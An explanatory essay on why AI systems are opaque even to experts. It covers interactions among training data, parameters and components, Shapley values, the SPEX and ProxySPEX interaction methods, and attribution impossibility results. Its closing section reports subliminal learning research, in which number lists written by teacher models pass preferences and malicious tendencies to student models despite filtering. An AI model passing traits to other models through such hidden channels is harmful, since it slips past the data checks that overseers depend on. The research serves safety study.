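# Why complex AI systems are opaque: interactions among data, parameters and components

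## What does it mean to call an AI system opaque?

An AI system is opaque to a person who, even with full access to it, cannot explain why it produced a particular output or how it came to be the way it is. The word does not imply secrecy. The engineers who build a large language model (a program that generates text, like the ones behind chat assistants) can print every number in it and log every multiplication it performs, but may still be unable to explain why it ranked one job applicant above another. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that humans do not program such models directly and that the strategies the models learn in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". With the tools they had at the time, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand what a model did with a prompt of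 some tens of words, and they saw only a fraction of the computation.

That is an unusual position for the makers of a machine to be in, and it comes from the way they make it.

### How training sets the parameters

Most current AI systems contain a neural network, which is in effect a very long arithmetical formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A large language model has billions of them. As *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) describes, developers choose the formula's general shape, called the architecture, along with a learning algorithm and training data, but the training process sets the value of each parameter.

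The process is easiest to follow in a model small enough to work by hand. Suppose a formula estimates the monthly rent of a flat, in hundreds of euros, as

$$w_1 \times \text{bathrooms} + w_2 \times \text{rooms}$$

and both parameters start at 1. The training data are a list of flats with their actual rents. The first flat on the list has one bathroom and two rooms and rents for 5. The formula gives 3, which is too low. A loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is; here it can be the square of the error, so $(3-5)^2 = 4$.

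Next comes the gradient, which is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. For this flat the entries are −4 for $w_1$ and −8 for $w_2$: raising either one would shrink the loss, and raising $w_2$ would shrink it twice as fast. A gradient update moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

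$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient and $\eta$ the step size. With a step size of 0.05 the parameters become 1.2 and 1.4, the estimate rises to 4, and the loss falls from 4 to 1. Then the next flat takes its turn.

Developers train a language model in the same way, on a much larger scale. The training data are text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. The training software computes the gradient for all the model's billions of parameters at once, averages it over a batch of passages, updates the parameters, and repeats the process a huge number of times.

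What the procedure aims at fits on one line. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, writes it as the search for a function $\hat f$ that minimises the expected loss over the distribution $P$ from which the training examples come:

$$R_P(\hat f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\left[L(\hat f(X), Y)\right]$$

The formula has a term for error but none for whether a person could follow how $\hat f$ gets from $X$ to $Y$. Developers can test $\hat f$ on examples they held back from training, and a good score is a reason to expect good outputs on similar inputs, but it doesn't show how $\hat f$ produces them.

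### How a finished model produces an answer

The parameters stay fixed after training. To use the model, a computer performs a forward pass, in which it turns the input into a list of numbers and sends that list through the network's layers in order. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own parameters, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing every negative sum with zero. It then passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are the activations. Unlike the parameters, which are the same for every user and question, the activations change with each input.

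Each forward pass of a language model produces probabilities for the next token. Software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes roughly 500 passes, each of which depends on the tokens chosen before it.

People usually use a model as one part of a larger system, such as a chat assistant. The operator's software places a system prompt (standing instructions that the user usually does not see) before the user's question. A router may send the request to one of several models. A search tool may add web pages to the text, a filter may block the answer before it reaches the user, and serving software schedules the computation alongside other users' requests. The system's components are everything in the deployed system except the model's parameters. Engineers write most of them as ordinary code, though a router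 or a filter is often a trained model itself.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise, and the machinery itself

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of technology, divided the opacity of algorithms into three kinds according to its source, and much of the later literature starts from that division. The first is secrecy, when a company or government withholds its code and data. The second is lack of expertise, when the code may be public but the people it affects lack the training to read it. The third comes from the way machine learning works at the scale at which people apply it. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, quotes Burrell's description of this third kind as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in a very large number of dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Creel sets the first two aside and considers only the opacity that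 troubles skilled people who already have access, which is also the kind discussed here.

Separating these kinds of opacity is useful in practice because disclosure rules can end secrecy and education can reduce illiteracy in code, but neither does much about the complexity of the model itself. If a developer publishes the training program, the data, the logs, and every parameter of the finished model, any competent engineer can run the model and reproduce its forward passes. (Real releases usually disclose less, and many developers who publish weights keep the training data secret.) Duede grants that such a network is fully transparent in a plain mathematical sense, since all the weights are open to inspection and a computer can do the sums. But the engineer still lacks an account of how the parts interact and what each contributes to the output. Zednik similarly argues that even when the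 individual parameter values are known, they may combine nonlinearly, which makes it nearly impossible to understand or predict what the network will do with a given input.

Burrell's list is probably too short. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) extends it to eight sources. One addition is lost knowledge, as with business software in COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s whose last generation of specialists is retiring. Another is missing tools, which makes it harder to tell how much of the opacity comes from "the machinery itself". When an expert can't explain a network, it is hard to know whether the right tools are missing or nobody could ever explain it.

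Mann and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "complexity", a word that authors in this field often leave undefined. In their account, a system can be complex because it has a great many elements, as a long decision tree does, or because of the way its elements interact. Their examples of interaction are nonlinearity, feedback loops, and kludges, the makeshift patches that programmers add to get something working and that later behave unexpectedly. A neural network has both an enormous number of elements and plenty of interaction among them, so observing that it is complex and opaque does not establish which of the two makes it opaque.

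### Opaque to whom?

The standard definition of opacity comes from the study of computer simulations and predates the current wave of AI. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is *essentially* opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thought that most computational science is essentially opaque to humans, because no person or group can examine and justify every element of the computation between a model and its output.

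So opacity is relative to what a person knows, and the same program can be opaque to one person and clear to another, or opaque today and clear next year. It also depends on which elements count as "relevant". If every electrical event in the processor counted, a pocket calculator would be opaque to everybody. Zednik treats an element as relevant when the person can cite it to explain some other element or the final output, so different people need to know different elements. In Zednik's example of a system that scores loan applications, a bank teller needs to know only what the input fields and the risk score mean. The engineer who has to repair the system needs to know the variables in between, which may be parameters or more abstract properties that the network represents and that match no single parameter.

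A complete record of a system may not help people understand it. Humphreys illustrates this with an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. If a computer could follow each molecule in a glass of water, it would produce "a mountain of computer tape" in which nobody would recognise turbulence or temperature. The tape would contain all the facts, but not in a form that people could use to answer their questions about water. A printout of a language model's activations would be hard to use for much the same reason.

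Mann and colleagues object that a definition of opacity tied to the knower draws attention to the knower's limitations, when for some systems the better remedy is to change the system. Creel objects to Humphreys's emphasis on computations being too fast for people to follow, because this is true of any sum on a modern computer, and a person can read the log afterwards. Creel accepts that the log's length is a real obstacle, since checking it by hand could take more than a lifetime. But Creel thinks a second source of opacity would remain even if somebody checked every step, because they still could not understand how all the steps interact to produce the result, or how much each one contributed.

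Whether anything is *essentially* opaque is harder to settle. Zednik takes Humphreys' "impossible" to mean impossible given practical limits on time, money and computing power. On that reading, better methods of analysis could reduce the number of systems that count as essentially opaque. This seems the safer reading for AI, where the methods keep changing.

### Algorithm, code and run

Creel proposes three levels of transparency, and a system can be clear at one level and obscure at another. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, on specific hardware with specific data.

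Ordinary scientific software can fail at any of these levels. Climate models accumulate patches that have no theoretical motivation, and the algorithm on paper may eventually no longer describe what the program does. As an example at the level of code, Creel cites cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey who computed the same quantity with two standard software packages and found coding errors that their field had not known about. When cosmic rays flip bits in the detectors of a balloon-borne telescope, the fault occurs during the run, and reading the program would not reveal it. Creel argues that knowledge of one level does not guarantee knowledge of another.

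Given a neural network's weights and an image, one can trace the response of every artificial neuron (a single unit in a layer) and work out how the network will classify the image. Creel points out that this tracing does not explain why the network got the image right, how much each neuron contributed, or why another network might classify it differently. In Creel's scheme, the network therefore lacks transparency at the level of the algorithm. Duede, applying the same scheme, holds that structural transparency is missing too, since nobody can say how the distribution of weights carries out whatever the network has learned. The two differ mostly over what counts as the code. Any programmer can read the short program that multiplies the matrices, but the learned procedure is in the weights.

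Creel adds in a note that a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms, a learning algorithm and the algorithm it produces. Developers know the learning algorithm well because they wrote it. The rent example above contains all the essential parts of a learning algorithm.

### Two questions, two kinds of opacity

A doctor can defend a diagnosis of cancer by pointing to features of the case at hand, such as a patch in the upper corner of the scan that looks like a tumour. The doctor can also appeal to the past cases that formed their judgement, such as earlier patients with matching symptoms who turned out to have cancer.

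People ask for both sorts of explanation from AI systems, and either can be unavailable. A model has inference opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to its output. It has training opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say how, in general, its parameters resulted from its training data. Both definitions include "in general" because explaining a few cases is not enough to make a model transparent. Creel notes that a program may have one path that anybody can trace, such as the one taken when an input immediately triggers an error message, and that this would be a poor reason to call the whole program transparent.

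The rent formula shows that we can understand how a model produces its outputs without knowing how its training data produced its parameters. With only two parameters, anyone can see that the formula adds a certain amount per bathroom and a certain amount per room. But after ten thousand updates, nobody can tell from the final values alone which flats pushed $w_2$ up to where it is. The distinction also matters to whoever has to act on a bad output. An engineer who suspects that a hiring model penalises gaps in employment wants to know what the model does with such a gap, but to prevent the same fault in the next model, the engineer needs to know which training examples produced it.

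### The claim under test

An AI system can be opaque even to experts with full access to it. One explanation is that interactions cause the opacity. Factors interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. If effects simply added up, an explanation could list each factor's contribution. The list might be very long, but each entry would be true regardless of the others. When factors interact, the contribution of each depends on the others. The main rival explanation is that size is enough to make a system opaque, since nobody can hold billions of numbers in mind, whether or not they interact.

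Interactions can arise in four places. Training examples interact with the parameters they change. In the rent model, the flat that changed both weights would have changed neither if they had already been 1 and 2, because the estimate would then have been exactly 5. Examples also interact with one another. If two documents state the same obscure fact, deleting only one may not change the trained model, but deleting both may remove the fact from its answers. Parameters interact with one another because each layer multiplies what the previous layers produced, and a weight that multiplies a zero has no effect, however large it is. In a deployed system, the model also interacts with the system's other components, so a search tool that corrects the model's answers under one system prompt may mislead it under another.

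## What is an interaction, and why does it make explanation hard?

To measure how far the joint effect of two factors, A and B, departs from the sum of their separate effects, a researcher runs the system four times: with both factors, with A alone, with B alone, and with neither. If $f$ is the output, the interaction is

$$I(A,B) = f(AB) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\varnothing)$$

where $f(\varnothing)$ is the output with neither factor. Suppose a bank's software estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent, and two things can raise the estimate: a login from a new device and an unusually large sum. Here are three ways such a system might behave.

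| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| New device only | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Large sum only | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Interaction | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Shapley value of each factor | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

System 1 raises its estimate only when both factors are present. System 2 adds 0.4 for each factor, whether or not the other is present. System 3 raises its estimate if either factor is present, and the second factor adds nothing more.

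With more than two factors, the interaction of A and B can depend on what else is present. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots, therefore computes the same four-way difference against many backgrounds and averages the results. Interactions among three or more factors follow the same pattern of alternating plus and minus signs.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose a system scores 0.1 with neither factor, 0.2 with either one alone and 0.4 with both, so that each factor doubles the score. The interaction is 0.1, but it is zero if the researcher first takes logarithms of the scores. It also isn't always obvious what it means to test a system without a factor. Researchers usually "remove" a word by replacing it with a neutral placeholder, which leaves a sentence that nobody would write. So researchers can't fully describe an interaction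 without stating which output they measured, on what scale, and what replaced the missing factor.

### Shapley values

The last row of the table gives one number per factor, the kind of score that most explanation tools report. This score, the Shapley value, comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. A factor's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that factor is added, taken over every possible order of adding the factors one at a time.

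With two factors there are two orders. In System 1, the new device changes nothing if it comes first (0.1 stays 0.1) and adds 0.8 if it comes second (0.1 becomes 0.9), so its average is 0.4. In System 2 it adds 0.4 in either order. In System 3 it adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which again averages 0.4. For a set $N$ of $n$ factors the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\right]$$

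where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in $S$ come before factor $i$.

As *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) sets out, this is the only rule that meets four reasonable-sounding conditions. The scores add up to the whole change in output, interchangeable factors get equal scores, a factor that never changes the output gets zero, and a factor's score for the sum of two systems is the sum of its scores for each. Because the single-factor scores must add up to the whole change, the rule can't give a separate score to an effect that belongs to a pair, so it has to split System 1's 0.8 equally between the two factors.

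A customer with a blocked payment may want to know whether using their old device would have helped. They receive the same explanation in all three systems, even though using the old device would have lowered the estimate to 0.1 in System 1 and 0.5 in System 2, and left it at 0.9 in System 3.

Interactions are common in language. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review that contains the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately credit both "never" and "fails" with making the review positive, although each word is negative on its own and they express praise only in combination.

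### Counting the combinations

In a system without interactions, explaining 1,000 factors would take 1,001 runs, one with no factors present and one with each factor alone. If factors can interact in pairs, the researcher must also test 499,500 pairs, and if they can interact in threes, about 166 million triples. If any combination might matter, the researcher must test every subset. Twenty factors have 1,048,576 subsets, and each additional factor doubles that number.

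In small systems, it is still feasible to test every combination of parts. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) covers all 32 combinations of five add-ons to a language-model agent, and a dozen neurons would need 4,096 runs. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki et al., 2026) stops exhaustive testing at 25 factors. In *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025), each test that switched off parts of an eight-billion-parameter language model took about 1.7 seconds. At that speed, testing every subset of 20 parts would take almost three weeks, and every subset of 30 parts about 58 years.

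Exhaustive testing becomes infeasible when an AI system is large and its parts interact. Size alone, which some consider enough to make AI systems opaque, would only make explanation tedious, because the work would grow in proportion to the number of parts. When parts interact, exhaustive testing has to cover every subset of them, and the number of subsets grows exponentially. That number is a worst case, because it assumes that any subset might matter.

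### SPEX: looking for the few that matter

Kang's group at the University of California, Berkeley, expects the worst case to be rare. Their algorithm, SPEX, assumes that only a few interactions are large (sparsity) and that each of those involves only a handful of factors. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) provides independent support for sparsity, reporting that in language models a small fraction of interactions had relatively large magnitudes and the vast majority were close to zero.

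SPEX begins by masking. The software hides a chosen set of words, sentences or image patches, runs the model on the rest, and records one number, such as the model's score for "positive review". After thousands of runs with different masks, a Fourier transform rewrites the outputs as a sum of simple patterns, one for each subset $T$ of the inputs:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T)$$

Here $S$ is the set of inputs left visible. The pattern for $T$ is $+1$ when an even number of the inputs in $T$ are visible and $-1$ when an odd number are. The coefficient $F(T)$ measures how much that pattern contributes. With two factors, the coefficient of the pair is a quarter of the interaction in the table, so it is 0.2 for System 1 and 0 for System 2.

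Computing all the coefficients directly would again require evaluating every subset. Kang and colleagues instead design the masks so that the coefficients fall into a few hundred groups, and finding each group's total takes little computation. Since few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient. To identify its subset, they shift the masks in a planned way. Each shift flips the signs of some coefficients, so every subset produces its own sequence of signs. They took the design of these sequences from error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels, so a standard decoder can identify the subset even when smaller coefficients add noise. The algorithm then subtracts what it has found from the other groups, which often reveals another large coefficient, and repeats.

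The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. The main experiments used 21,504 runs for texts of 12 to 36 units and 43,008 runs for texts of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 units. Both models were small. DistilBERT classified film reviews, and a Llama model with three billion parameters answered questions.

Kang and colleagues tested the recovered formula by measuring how well it predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks for each text. Their faithfulness score is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The table compares SPEX with the best method that assigns one number per input, for the shortest and longest texts in each of three datasets.

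| Task | Length of text | SPEX | Best one-factor method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions that draw on several articles (HotpotQA) | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Questions that need counting or sorting (DROP) | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 |

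The gap is largest on short HotpotQA texts, where one would expect interactions to matter most because the model has to combine facts from different sentences. The gap shrinks on long texts. On DROP, SPEX leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained, and one can't tell from the score alone whether the model has too many interactions for the method or the researchers made too few runs.

For the longest reviews, SPEX used an average of 82 coefficients, far fewer than one per word, and still predicted the model's output better than methods that assign a separate number to every word. An explanation that includes interactions can therefore be shorter than one that leaves them out.

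The most persuasive example is a modified trolley problem, the ethical dilemma about diverting a runaway tram. In Kang and colleagues' version, the trolley was heading *away* from the people on the track, so there was no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, still answered incorrectly 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) then tested both explanations in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero.

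*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that SPEX has a track record on only a few datasets and does not produce hypotheses that would improve a model's reasoning. The synonym test partly answers this objection, since it changed the model's behaviour as the explanation predicted, but it involved only one puzzle.

### ProxySPEX: nested interactions and fitted trees

Tens of thousands of runs is a lot for explaining one answer. ProxySPEX reduces this number by further assuming that strong interactions are nested, meaning that if three words matter jointly, the pairs among them usually matter too. Butler and Agarwal's team tested this assumption on film reviews and captioned images. They took the interactions with the largest coefficients and measured how often the subsets formed by dropping one member also had some of the largest coefficients. The rate was consistently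 above 80%. But they ran this test only after SPEX had reached a faithfulness above 0.9, so it is weaker evidence about tasks where SPEX does poorly.

ProxySPEX masks inputs at random and trains gradient boosted trees to predict the model's outputs. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions ("Is word 3 visible? If so, is word 7?"), and boosting adds many trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Because each chain grows one question at a time, trees are good at learning large combinations that build on smaller ones. An exact procedure then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, and about 200 of these are enough.

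Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ runs for $n$ inputs, which is 4,096 to 16,384 for a text of 256 words. ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the runs. It was more faithful than LASSO, a regression that fits one coefficient per input, by 28–31% on film reviews, 14–19% on DROP, 11–26% on HotpotQA and 4–20% on captioned images. Every method's faithfulness stayed below 0.4 on HotpotQA, so the gain there is relative to a low score.

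The procedure works on anything that a researcher can remove. Removing training examples means retraining the model without them, and the ProxySPEX analysis of an image classifier used 300,000 such retrainings. Removing an attention head, a part of a language model that carries information from one token to another, means setting its output to zero. Butler and colleagues did this in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model answering multiple-choice questions on American history. They took three layers, or 96 heads, at a time and measured the model's accuracy with 5,000 random subsets of heads switched on.

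The separate effects of individual attention heads made up 80% of what ProxySPEX recovered in layers 1 to 3, 67% in layers 14 to 16, and 51% in the last three layers, with most of the remainder coming from interactions between heads in the same layer. How much a one-factor account misses therefore varies a good deal, even within one model.

Whether interactions need to be included also depends on the question. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that ignores interactions and looks only for the heads that matter most for arithmetic. With 300 runs, it searched all 1,024 heads of a Llama model and did about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500 runs on 96 heads. ProxySPEX normally uses ten times as many runs, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it suggests that someone who only wants to know which parts matter can often leave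 interactions out.

The fitted trees may also differ from the model. ProxySPEX reports the interactions in the trees, so any errors in the trees carry over to the explanation. Thies and colleagues add a correction that estimates what the trees missed. Their method had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, but the correction is reliable only with fewer than about 30 factors or a very large number of runs. For interactions of up to $k$ factors out of $n$, the number of runs must greatly exceed $n^{k-1}$, which is a million for triples among 1,000 factors. When there are too many factors for the available runs, they recommend relying on the trees alone.

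### A proof about feature scores

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on one-factor scores that no amount of computing can remove. The theorem covers every method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over some baseline cases. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, another common method, meet both conditions.

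Suppose someone wants to use such scores to decide whether a model behaves in a certain way near a given case, for instance whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan. Call the test's sensitivity the probability that it detects the behaviour when it is there, and its specificity the probability that it correctly reports its absence, each for the least favourable model. Then

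$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

and a coin toss does equally well. The theorem requires that the class of possible models be rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks are, and that the baseline include cases some distance from the one in question.

A model with one input, income, shows why. If the model's output is 0.6 for the applicant and 0.2 for the baseline case, completeness fixes the score for income at 0.4, whether the output is rising or falling at the applicant's income. The proof generalises this to show that for any behaviour near the applicant and any score, there is a model that has both, because one can adjust the model's output for inputs far from the applicant's to produce that score.

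The example contains no interaction, because income is the only input. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the sign of the score can be wrong at least a quarter of the time for a family of simple one-input curves. So the theorem supports the interaction account of opacity less than it may seem to. It shows that a single number can't describe a curve, which is a different problem from the one in the fraud example.

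The theorem concerns worst cases, and trained networks might not be among them. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each, and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler methods that measure only the model's immediate response to small changes sometimes did much better on tables, though not on images. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. Under an assumption about how sharply the output can change, about 20,000 queries would reveal with over 90% sensitivity whether a model responds to a group of ten pixels. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

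One way to deal with that exponential is to assume sparsity, meaning that interactions are few. The theorem allows for this because it applies only when the user can't rule out most of the models that might have produced the scores, and assuming sparsity rules out a great many. SPEX also addresses the different question of what happens when inputs are removed rather than changed slightly, so it doesn't show the loan applicant what a small rise in income would do.

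Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define precisely how such assumptions matter. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. They prove that SHAP scores are not informative if the model could be any decision tree. The scores become informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. Limiting a tree's depth also limits how many factors can interact, since a tree with at most three splits on any path can't contain an interaction among more than three factors.

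For language models, researchers have observed the corresponding limit only in the models and texts they have tried, and Kang and colleagues say that SPEX can fail without it. A user can at least check whether it holds in a particular case by hiding new combinations of words and comparing the model's output with the explanation's prediction.

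## Why can't developers say how training produced a model's parameters?

Developers would struggle to say what any one training example contributed to a model's parameters, because the effect of an example depends on the parameters the model has when it is trained on that example. They would struggle even though they wrote the learning algorithm and can replay all of training if they keep the data, the order of the examples, and the parameters after every update.

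### One example, two starting points

A model with two parameters can show the problem. It predicts $w_1 w_2 x$ for an input $x$, the loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.1. One copy of the model starts at $(1, 1)$ and another at $(2, 0.5)$. The product $w_1 w_2$ is 1 in both copies, so they give the same output for every input and testing cannot tell them apart.

Now both copies train on one example, with $x = 1$ and $y = 2$. Each predicts 1, which is 1 too low. The gradient entry for each weight is the error multiplied by the *other* weight, so the copies get different updates.

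| | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | (1, 1) | (2, 0.5) |
| Prediction before | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, −2) |
| Weights after one update | (1.1, 1.1) | (2.05, 0.7) |
| Prediction after | 1.21 | 1.435 |

The example moved the second copy's prediction about twice as far. In general, one update on an example with $x = 1$ changes the product to

$$w_1w_2 + \eta e\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2) + \eta^2 e^2\, w_1w_2$$

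where $\eta$ is the step size and $e$ is the shortfall, $y - w_1w_2$. The sum of squares is 2 for the first copy and 4.25 for the second, and nothing in the outputs reveals it.

More training doesn't remove the difference. If both copies keep training on this example in very small steps, both end up predicting 2, but the first has weights of about (1.41, 1.41) and the second about (2.15, 0.93). They compute the same function again, but training on the next example would again change them differently.

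The order of the examples also matters. Suppose a second example, with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, contradicts the first. If the weights start at (1, 1), one update on each example gives a prediction of 0.935 when the example with $y = 2$ comes first, and 1.014 when it comes second. The interaction between the examples is −0.085 in the first order and −0.006 in the second, so nobody can say how much they interact without specifying which came first. Order also affects a model with only one weight, because each update depends on the error remaining after the previous one, but the two predictions are then 0.99 and 1.01, a gap about a quarter as large.

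### Training as a complex system

Real networks multiply weights together in the same way, through many layers and over many updates. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that this makes training a complex system in the scientific sense, like the weather or an ecosystem. The weights are the system's state, the update rule is its law of motion, and the training data are its environment. Their term "learning opacity" is broader than training opacity because it also covers questions such as why training converges quickly or slowly. They name three properties that cause learning opacity.

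One reason is sensitivity to initialization. In some equations, a tiny change in the starting value soon produces a completely different result. This is a serious problem for weather forecasters because nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly. Developers, however, know their initial weights exactly, so Stein and Raidl argue that the sensitivity instead undermines what they call pragmatic understanding, the ability to foresee the general character of a result without running the calculation, and to steer it.

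The rule software uses to draw a network's initial weights at random can affect the result of training. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio found in 2010 that drawing the weights from two uniform distributions with different ranges could lead to test errors up to 12% apart. Kaiming He and colleagues reported in 2015 that a network converged under one bell-shaped distribution but failed to converge under another that differed in a single parameter.

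These effects are large, but they are weak evidence for lasting opacity. Both groups also worked out how wide the distribution should be by calculating how signals grow or shrink from layer to layer, and their recipes became standard. This is the kind of pragmatic understanding that Stein and Raidl find missing. The studies also compare distributions, whereas the two-weight example depends on a model's particular starting weights.

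The second property is feedback. Each weight's update depends on the gradient, which depends on all the current weights, so every update changes the gradient. In the two-weight model, $w_1$ changes in proportion to $w_2$, and vice versa. Stein and Raidl compare this to predators and prey, where each population limits the other. They suggest that feedback may be why nobody has a usable theory of how the individual weights of a realistic network evolve. Researchers therefore generalise from experiments, which brings the usual statistical problems. Experimenters favour set-ups that support their own method, define key concepts loosely, and use tests whose assumptions rarely hold. Some published results have failed to replicate.

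Finally, training is sensitive to the data, as it is meant to be, and also to their order. Stein and Raidl cite experiments on curriculum learning, in which developers present easy examples first. In one, a network learned to classify shapes by starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving to more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles, and its accuracy on new shapes depended on when the switch came. The philosopher Anders Søgaard goes further and treats dependence on order as the cause of training opacity. Stein and Raidl hold that sensitivity to data and their order also limits pragmatic understanding. They say nobody has studied whether it also prevents researchers from finding explanations that carry over from one dataset to another.

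Stein and Raidl's most striking example is an experiment in Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Koh and Liang froze every layer of an image classifier except the last, which they trained on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. They then altered one training picture so slightly that it looked the same to a person. The retrained classifier changed its answer on 16 of 30 test photographs of a particular dog. Stein and Raidl conclude that even experts can't always foresee the effects of training data by looking at it.

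That is right as a claim about looking, but it is much weaker evidence than it sounds that training is unpredictable. Koh and Liang found the alteration by a deliberate search, which was possible because they had a formula, called an influence function, to estimate in advance how each change to the picture would affect the network's predictions on the test photographs. Their alterations changed the pixels only slightly, but in the network's last feature layer they moved the pictures about as far as a typical training picture lies from the centre of its class. Koh and Liang also trained only the last layer, which amounts to logistic regression, a standard statistical method whose best-fitting weights don't depend on where training starts. The experiment therefore involves little of the feedback that Stein and Raidl describe.

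### Is some of this opacity irreducible?

Stein and Raidl argue that a network could not learn as it does without these three properties, so some of the opacity may be impossible to reduce. They say that reducing it, except by building interpretable algorithms from the start, "might be a pipe dream".

Training does have these three properties, but they aren't enough to make it opaque. The two-weight model has them all. Its response to an example depends on its starting point, its weights feed back on each other, and the order of the data changes the result. Yet one line of algebra gives the exact effect of every update. The likely missing factor is the number of weights that take part in the feedback, so the rival explanation, that size causes opacity, is partly right. Opacity seems to require both size and interaction, since a large model whose weights did not affect each other's updates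 would only need more lines of easy algebra.

Stein and Raidl mention a possible way around this problem. Two short equations describe how predator and prey populations rise and fall, even though nobody can write a formula for each hunt. Training may also have regularities at a coarser level than individual weights. Researchers have found a few, but also many difficulties, in a phenomenon called subliminal learning.

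### A preference that passes through lists of numbers

Subliminal learning occurs when a model picks up a trait from training data that contain no reference to it. Alex Cloud, a research fellow at Anthropic, and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. In their experiments, a "teacher" model generated the data and a "student" model trained on them.

Brodsky's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* describes the best-known version of the experiment. Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". They filtered out anything that did not fit a strict format or that referred to the trait. Then they took a second copy of the original model, without the preference, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the lists. When they asked this student model about its favourite animal,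 it showed a measurable preference for owls.

The same thing happened with computer code and worked solutions to mathematics problems, and with harmful traits as well as a fondness for owls. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that students trained on number lists from teachers that gave malicious answers became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers too, even though Cloud's group had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

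The transfer failed when teacher and student came from different base models. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, passed the trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but had no effect on Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Even between copies of Qwen2.5, the trait transferred only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes, out of all the animals Cloud's group tried.

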